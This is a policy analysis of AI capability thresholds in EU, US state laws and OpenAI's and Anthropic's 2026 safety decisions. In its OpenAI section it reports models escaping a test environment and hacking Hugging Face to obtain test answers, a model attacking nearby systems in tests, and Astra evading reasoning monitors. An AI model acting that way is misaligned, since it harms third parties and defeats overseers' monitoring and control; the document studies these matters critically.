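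Training compute is a disputed metric that already binds developers, so the laws that use it are a good test of this method. The EU's AI Act uses compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, counts the compute used for initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data toward that total.

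Article 52 lets a developer contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The model stays classified if the Commission finds the developer's arguments insufficient. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so the Act provides a way to correct both wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions.

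The comparison with the most advanced models is a weakness, because a model does not become harmless when other models improve. OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the expert virologists who took the virology test in April 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. If o3 could help a novice make a weapon then, it still can. A developer should have to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, whatever other models can do.

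The Commission can change the number without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or hardware, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects within three months. The Commission has this power even though the number is in the main text of the Act, so including a power to amend a number matters more than where the drafter puts it.

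Recital 111, in the version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Someone could test whether they are, but Article 51 does not require anyone to do so by a set date. It also requires no stronger evidence for raising the threshold than for lowering it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

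The EU's Code of Practice adds thresholds based on capability. It covers four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A developer that signs the Code generally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what its model has reached, so the developer has to add another if the model reaches the highest one. However, the developer decides how far away the next tier is.

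### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes by the developer. This is a definition, not a presumption, so a developer cannot avoid its duties by proving that a model above the threshold is harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model below it. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

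New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its law, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation reports that the amendments removed the earlier version's $100 million minimum compute cost and its coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Developers now have a single definition across the two states, but New York's law no longer includes the distillation provision, which was aimed at a known gap in the compute threshold.

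| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | Rebuttable presumption | Definition | Definition |
| Can officials add a model below it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The legislature |
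| Scheduled review | None in Article 51 | Yearly, from January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 |

Illinois uses the same number in a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An auditor can check whether a developer applied its own thresholds, and the findings are useful evidence for revising the law.

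California's review procedure is the more developed of the two in the table. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. But the department only advises the legislature, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ unless legislators change it.

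New York's regulator will also recommend updates, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the regulator can adopt rules to implement the Act. Those rules could probably clarify how developers count their compute, but a regulator ordinarily cannot change a number set by statute.

Both states make the less important threshold harder to change. The compute threshold determines which developers the law covers and needs frequent updates, but only legislators can change it. Large developers set the capability thresholds, which determine what safeguards a model gets, in their own frameworks. They can loosen these thresholds at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not require evidence that the looser threshold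 is still safe. A legislature could let a regulator update the compute threshold and require developers to meet an evidence standard before they loosen capability thresholds.

AEI would probably object to a regulator writing capability thresholds, since it argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that governments should start by requiring transparency. That is a good argument against naming a test in a statute, but a weaker one against a rule whose test a regulator can replace in six months. Such a regulator would, however, need technical staff that few governments have.

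One part of the state laws deserves copying. Both exclude the risk from information that people can get in a substantially similar form from public sources other than foundation models. Companies therefore cannot dismiss a model's dangerous advice on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives it. Otherwise, each release could justify the next. The drawback is that such a law may restrict a model even when doing so prevents little additional harm.

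### How well compute tracks capability

When President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. It also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would double about every 13 months.

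The Center treats this growth as a defect because lawmakers meant to cover a handful of systems, but whether it is one depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to supervise the few leading developers, the threshold needs to rise with the frontier. But 200 models might be the right number for a law meant to prevent a particular harm, because they might all be able to cause it.

The more serious problem is that a compute threshold can miss capable models. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to produce the same ability. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and the amount needed halves every year. In two years it would require 0.75 × 10²⁶, so the state laws would not cover a new model with that ability. The amount needed would fall below the EU's threshold in about five years.

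Developers can also derive a smaller model from a larger one by removing parts of it, storing its numbers less precisely, or training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. For distillation, the EU's counting method should include the compute used to generate the outputs, but apparently not the much larger amount used to train the original model. None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, although recent reasoning models get much of their ability from working longer on each answer.

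A fixed threshold can therefore cover more harmless models and miss more dangerous ones at the same time. Critics of SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53 that California's governor vetoed in 2024, similarly worried that it would miss smaller models whose developers had reached concerning capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Raising the threshold misses more dangerous models and lowering it covers more harmless ones, so correcting both errors takes a second indicator. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, would use spending on AI development to help decide which companies count as large. That still measures the developer rather than what its model can do.

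The Center gives good reasons to expect errors but does not measure how often they happen. Kearns found that size alone is a poor guide to a model's test scores, which suggests that errors are common. But size is not the same as compute, and those tests did not measure dangerous abilities.

Compute still has practical advantages. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can estimate compute before training, but can only test a model's abilities once it exists. Compute is also simpler than a laboratory trial, though outsiders usually have to estimate it unless the developer discloses it. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must run tests, but not whether a model is too dangerous to release.

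The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. This proposal faces the Institute for Security and Technology's objection that the necessary tests do not exist and that the companies would help write them. A legislature could answer this by keeping the compute threshold in force until independent researchers have checked the new tests.

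### A model clause

The following clause applies the method to biological weapons. Its numbers are placeholders that a legislature or regulator would have to defend.

> **Statute**
>
> 1. A developer may not give the public unrestricted access to an AI model that substantially helps people without specialist training to cause mass casualties with a biological agent, compared with what they could do without an AI model.
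> 2. The regulator shall presume that a model gives such help if it reaches the level in the Annex. The developer may rebut this presumption with the evidence described in the Annex. The regulator may apply paragraph 1 to a model below the level after publishing evidence of such help and hearing the developer.
> 3. The regulator shall review the Annex every 12 months, and within 60 days if half of newly tested models reach the level. It shall commission, at the developers' expense, independent studies of whether the indicator predicts such help.
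> 4. The regulator may loosen the Annex only on published evidence at least as strong as the evidence for the current version. An indicator remains in force until another indicator or paragraph 5 replaces it.
> 5. If the regulator finds that no valid indicator exists, developers may offer new models above the compute threshold in the Annex only to vetted users. This restriction lasts 12 months, and the regulator may renew it once.
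> 6. When the Annex changes, developers have 90 days to bring released models into compliance. If they cannot recall a model, they must stop distributing it and notify the regulator.
>
> **Annex**
>
> - Indicator: the share of unpublished virology problems that the model solves.
> - Level: the average score of virologists working in their own specialties.
> - Substantial help: at least doubling the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks.
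> - Rebuttal: a controlled trial that rules out substantial help.
> - Compute threshold for paragraph 5: 10²⁶ operations.
>
> **Guidance**
>
> Independent testers run the model with its filters off, search tools available and five attempts at each problem.

If this clause had been in force in 2025, it would have covered the leading models, because they already outscored virologists. That year's laboratory trial would not have rebutted the presumption, because its result did not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Developers would have had to limit access or pay for a larger trial.

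### When the test saturates

Suppose every new model solves more than 90% of the virology problems. The test can then no longer distinguish a model that helps with a few steps from one that can guide a novice through the whole process. All these models remain under the presumption because they score far above the level, so saturation produces false triggers rather than missed ones. If the regulator had instead set the level near the top of the scale, at 98% for instance, a few errors in the answer key could keep every model below it.

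Paragraph 3 requires the regulator to begin a review within 60 days. The regulator might consider a harder test in which models diagnose failed experiments from photographs and laboratory notes. It could run both tests on the same models to compare the scores, but it could not use that comparison to set the level for the new test, because every model scores above the old level. It would need evidence more directly related to the harm.

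Suppose independent researchers have run trials with three of the models. One model more than doubled novices' success, and the trials ruled out a doubling for the other two. The regulator could set the new level between that model's score and the other two. Three trials are not much evidence, so it should put the level closer to the two lower scores. This loosens the rule by freeing models below the new level from the presumption, but the trials provide the evidence that paragraph 4 requires.

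The old test stays in force until the new level takes effect, so a developer cannot use the changeover to release a dangerous model. The drawback is that harmless models stay restricted for perhaps six more months, unless their developers rebut the presumption sooner.

### When researchers reject the theory

Suppose large trials find no relationship between a model's virology score and how much it helps novices, showing that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, as people had assumed. If a statute restricted any model that outscored virologists, the legislature would have to amend it or leave a pointless restriction in force. Paragraph 1 of the model clause does not depend on that assumption, because it refers to the help people get from a model rather than the model's knowledge.

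Changes to the annex would depend on the rest of the evidence. If the trials showed that none of the models helped novices substantially, their developers could use the results to rebut the presumption, and the regulator could raise the level while it looked for a better test. If even low-scoring models doubled novices' success, the test would have been missing dangerous models. The regulator could then use its designation power to apply paragraph 1 to those models, and choose an indicator that better tracked how much a model helps novices, such as how well it corrects their mistakes on video.

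The trials might also discredit the test without establishing whether the models help. Paragraph 5 would then limit new models above the compute threshold to vetted users, regardless of the models' virology scores. Compute is a crude substitute for the test, but the restriction would be temporary, and developers could shorten it by helping researchers validate another test. If nobody had a valid test after two years, the restriction would end unless the legislature extended it. That could expose the public to a dangerous model, but otherwise a regulator could restrict every large model indefinitely without being able to measure the danger.

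Researchers might eventually conclude that no amount of advice lets untrained people make a biological weapon. In that case the mistake would be in paragraph 1, which the regulator has no power to change. The legislature would have to decide whether to repeal the duty or redirect it toward people with more training.

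## OpenAI's decision on its critical cyber threshold in 2026

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, the first time it had placed a model at that level. Five weeks earlier, outside experts using the same published definition had argued that other OpenAI models had already crossed the threshold.

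### Two tests and their undefined words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. A Critical model poses a new kind of threat and meets at least one of two tests.

A model meets the first test if, with tools but no human help, it can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits take advantage of flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model meets the second test if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

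The framework does not define its most important words. "Many" could mean three systems or three hundred. "Hardened" means protected against attack, but nearly all important software has some protection. The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably requires stronger ones, but how much stronger is unclear. Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most damaging flaws, so the sensible reading is that a model's exploits must include the most severe kind. The second test omits both "many" and severity levels, but it does not specify whether one successful attack is enough.

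The framework's description of the harm supports a strict reading of the threshold. It describes exploits "for all software" and attacks on military or industrial systems, and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who starts from that description would want more evidence than a break-in at one company.

Automated tests have preset levels that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but the advisory group cannot block the decision.

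### The dispute over the July incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They were after the answers to a cybersecurity test that they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

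Nolan quotes three critics. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported the designation because the models had worked independently over a weekend and used several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

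Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI could argue that the flaws in the incident were not severe enough to satisfy "all severity levels", or that the definition requires control over the core of an operating system. These objections apply only to the first test. The incident fits the second test better, since the models devised and carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, but it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel.

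OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Fortune (2026) later reported that the company had deactivated the unreleased model. The deactivation reduced the immediate danger but did not settle whether OpenAI had developed a Critical model without recognizing it.

The critics already had a reason to distrust OpenAI. In February, they accused it of skipping safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High cyber level. The safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework only partly supports this reply. It mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but its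 requirement for safeguards during large-scale internal use doesn't include that condition. OpenAI would find it harder to use this defense for the models in the July incident, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra, a different model, was not involved in the incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

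OpenAI had already stopped some work because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many uses of Astra. Smaller runs continued, partly so researchers could study the model's behavior and check the new safeguards.

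The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. No such monitoring had been running on the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

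OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company released the model on September 3.

Most users did not get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to give advanced functions first to a small group of testers, then to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model had the same ability in both cases, so the safety of the release depends on filters, refusal training, and user vetting.

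### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI reported many test results, but only some of them bear directly on the definition. The comparison model is GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Evaluation | Result for Astra | Bearing on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in browser software | 100% | Weak, because the flaws were known and the model may have seen some of them in training |
| A newer internal version, 20 recent flaws | Much higher success than Sol, and two previously unknown flaws found along the way | Some evidence for the first test |
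| Sandbox Bench, 22 challenges, nearly all involving unknown flaws | 10 solved, compared with 1 for Sol | Direct evidence about unknown flaws, but mostly in outer layers of defense |
| Expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Working exploits for both | The strongest evidence for the first test, but only two targets |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges in real software and hardware | 86 solved, compared with 34 for Sol, but none on "fully hardened" targets | Shows a wide range of targets, but counts against a strict reading of "hardened" |
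| CyScenarioBench, 10 long attack tasks | 9 solved at least once, with an average success rate of 59% | The closest evidence for the second test, though in a contained environment |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it recalled from memory. The expert-supervised attacks were more relevant. Experts gave the model a goal, the target software and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. It took 29 hours to break the browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. A rule therefore has to define "hardened" by specifying which protections must be switched on.

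Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two evaluations in the table. Its successful attacks involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which supports the case for "many" systems. But none of its attacks succeeded against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's findings conflict with OpenAI's if both mean the same thing by "hardened", but they could both be correct if Irregular's category is stricter.

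OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole and did not state which test Astra had met. Its summary loosely follows the first test, describing a model that can exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, but it omits the condition about severity levels. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited that condition or Irregular's result. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which the browser and operating system results make reasonable. But it announced the designation together with its finding that the safeguards were adequate, so it had less reason to resist the designation than it would have had in July.

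### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

At the Critical level, the framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version included detailed examples of safeguards for High models but no Critical standard. In it, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

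| Provision for Critical models | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused some work before the designation and continued the rest under stricter controls |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated Astra's test environments, encrypted its weights, monitored its use of tools and required alignment tests before internal use |
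| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Strengthened refusals and monitoring, and limited advanced cyber functions to vetted users |
| Update the framework first (an expectation, not a duty) | Announced a rewrite on August 18, but designated and released Astra under the old version |

OpenAI may have complied with the letter of the halt requirement. The requirement applies to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until it also judged the safeguards sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI never had to halt. Critics can reply that this reading makes the rule meaningless, since a company can always finish its safeguards before making the designation. The framework also called for extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but did not extend the halt to them.

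A better argument for partial pauses than the wording of the rule is that a complete halt could have stopped the experiments OpenAI needed to develop the safeguards. The company gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved research into more secure environments. A rule could make the same exception openly by halting training that increases capability while allowing contained tests and safety research.

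Outsiders still cannot easily judge whether the safeguards met a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* identifies two dangers, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and the system card describes the defenses against each. Neither document sets a general standard that the next model would also have to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance the safeguards should provide.

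The evidence on safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own searches found some bypasses that gave help with exploits, which it then addressed. But Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI's plan relies partly on reading that reasoning.

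### Whether an incident should count

The framework allowed OpenAI to consider the July incident because it requires the company to judge all the available evidence. It also treats capability test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model does something in the world that the company did not expect from its tests, the company should raise its estimate.

How much the incident should raise the probability that the unreleased model was Critical depends on how often a less capable model would do the same thing. Suppose OpenAI had put that probability at 10% beforehand and thought such an incident was five times as likely with a Critical model as with a High one. The incident would then raise the probability to about 36%. That would justify restrictions if a missed trigger were, say, ten times as harmful as a false one, even though it would not establish that the model was Critical.

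The absence of an incident is much weaker evidence. OpenAI built a test, based on the July events, that gave a model the chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult task. With the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, even though Astra is the more capable attacker. An incident depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, but the Critical definition covers only ability. Astra's good behavior was therefore relevant to whether OpenAI could release it safely, but not to whether it had crossed the threshold.

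An incident also involves conditions that a test designer would have controlled, such as how well the target was defended, and the developer holds much of the information about them. For these reasons, an incident should not automatically trigger the heaviest consequence. A rule could instead require the developer to immediately restrict the models involved, test them against the definition, and publish a decision with its reasons within a few weeks. OpenAI restricted its research after the incident, but *Path to Astra* gives no reasons for leaving those models below Critical.

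Under a capability threshold, a developer is expected to test a model, learn that it is dangerous and then add protection. In the July case, the harm occurred during the test. Developers therefore need to choose containment before a test, based on what the model might be able to do.

### What the "cannot rule out" finding achieved

The August 7 finding led OpenAI to start stronger protections 25 days before the designation. OpenAI extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. Governments and outside researchers also learned of the problem from the finding almost four weeks before the model's release. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face incident, so that pause should not be counted as an effect of the finding.

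If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks developing the model under weaker controls. It later judged the model to be Critical, so at least by its own assessment, acting on suspicion prevented a period of exposure and was not a false trigger.

But the framework did not specify what should follow a "cannot rule out" finding. It required OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, but it didn't list which activities had to stop or what would let them resume, so OpenAI decided these as it went along. Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 had a firmer basis, because its policy already placed the burden of proof on the company and specified the stronger safeguards. The Astra case also doesn't test how OpenAI would decide that a model was below the threshold, since the company never had to show what evidence would have cleared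 it.

### Rewriting the rule during the decision

OpenAI explained that it was rewriting the framework because developing and testing models becomes more dangerous as they improve, so safeguards have to cover all of training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just as a reaction to the breach.

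By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the revised framework, so outsiders cannot compare the two texts. Its later publications suggest the direction of the revision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) organizes OpenAI's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

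If the revised framework follows this pattern, its main change will be to start some duties before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Less would then depend on the meaning of "many" or "hardened". But a developer could replace a clear, if poorly defined, duty to halt with a general duty to document its reasoning, and outsiders would find it harder to tell when the developer had broken the new duty.

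This would be the second change to what happens at Critical. According to OpenAI (2025), the framework's first version let the company continue developing a model only if its risk score was "high" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version instead halts development until OpenAI specifies adequate standards. Both versions left the judgment to the company, but the first at least tied it to a score.

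A company can change a rule during a decision in good faith. The old framework lacked a Critical standard, and OpenAI had just learned that it had underestimated a model. It also kept the old definition and applied it to Astra, though it could have avoided the designation by raising the threshold. But OpenAI was choosing safeguards for a model it wanted to release, so it had a reason to treat the safeguards it could build in a few weeks as the ones the threshold required.

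Doubts about who applies the policy make a published standard more important. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the company had published a Critical standard before it tested Astra, outsiders could have checked the decision against it, regardless of which team made the decision.

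The law may not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, describes how the company meets legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. If the duty to halt appears only in the Preparedness Framework, regulators may struggle to enforce it, and OpenAI could remove it from the next version without changing its legal commitments.

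## Anthropic's decision on its AI research threshold in 2026

Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research poses an indirect risk because stronger models could arrive before people have properly tested the previous ones, and staff could understand less and less of how their company built its models. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. By then it had rewritten both the threshold's definition and the duties attached to it, whereas OpenAI had applied its existing definition to Astra.

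### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

The October 2024 version of the policy contained two alternative tests. A model would meet the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would meet the second if it observed or projected growth of about 1,000-fold in a single year in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so 1,000-fold is roughly two years of growth at that rate (35 × 35).

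In March 2025 Anthropic turned these tests into separate thresholds with different requirements. For a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to protect the weights against theft and write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, Anthropic needed security strong enough to resist governments, and it expected to need an affirmative case too. It also committed to pause training of comparable or stronger models if the required security was not ready.

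Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead. The new version of its policy kept the idea of compressing two years of progress into one. However, it relied on periodic risk reports instead of an affirmative case required when a model crossed a threshold.

The third definition took effect in July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can now meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect twice as much progress in a year as the company would make at a baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to accelerate progress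 even more.

| Definition | What Anthropic had to judge | What followed if the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researcher | Whether one model could do a junior employee's whole job | Security against theft and an affirmative case, with a pause in training if the security was not ready |
| Two years of progress in one | Whether effective compute was growing at twice its 2018–2024 rate | Stronger security and probably an affirmative case, with the same pause until February 2026 |
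| July 2026 wording | Whether capabilities were improving at twice a baseline rate, in substantial part because of AI | Planned monitoring, security research and alignment assessments, but no commitment to pause |

These definitions measure different things. A model might be unable to replace a junior researcher because it cannot handle a few awkward parts of the job, yet still speed up everyone else's work. The July definition would cover that danger, while the first would not. But the July definition measures the company's pace of research, whereas most safeguards apply to a particular model. If ten models and better internal tools together double the pace, the finding does not show which model the company should restrict.

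### Asking the staff

The entry-level test at first looked easier to apply than a measure of the company's pace, because testers could give a model research tasks and see whether it completed them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of those tests, so the company's judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

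In May 2026 METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor at answering such questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but even a survey of the whole company would measure only what employees believe about a model.

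METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automated any of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged, based partly on extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This helps in assessing whether a model can replace a research team, but provides little evidence of how much faster the team works with it.

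### Measuring the pace

To measure acceleration, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score that Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. Researchers plot each model's score against time, fit one line to the baseline period and another to the recent period, and divide the slopes:

acceleration = recent points per year ÷ baseline points per year

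One strong model is not enough to tell whether progress has sped up or has jumped once and returned to its old pace. Anthropic's trend line through the models up to Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only about one point above the line. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out when calculating the slope, which follows the best model at each date, because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

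METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to them. With these newer models included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point and traces how the estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later document and then to METR's 1.9.

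METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 nor 3 times the old pace would have surprised them. The figures from the index, as Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report them, show how much depends on the method:

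| Calculation | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval, covering only uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Most of the alternatives fitted the data about as well as the main analysis, so the data do not show which analysis is right. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would be a reason to doubt the acceleration because the later rise would look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would not be a reason to doubt it.

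The acceleration estimate depends as much on the baseline as on the recent trend. METR compared the past year with the nineteen months before it, when Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress the company made without significant help from AI. If that progress had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

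### How much is due to AI

A company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80% by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

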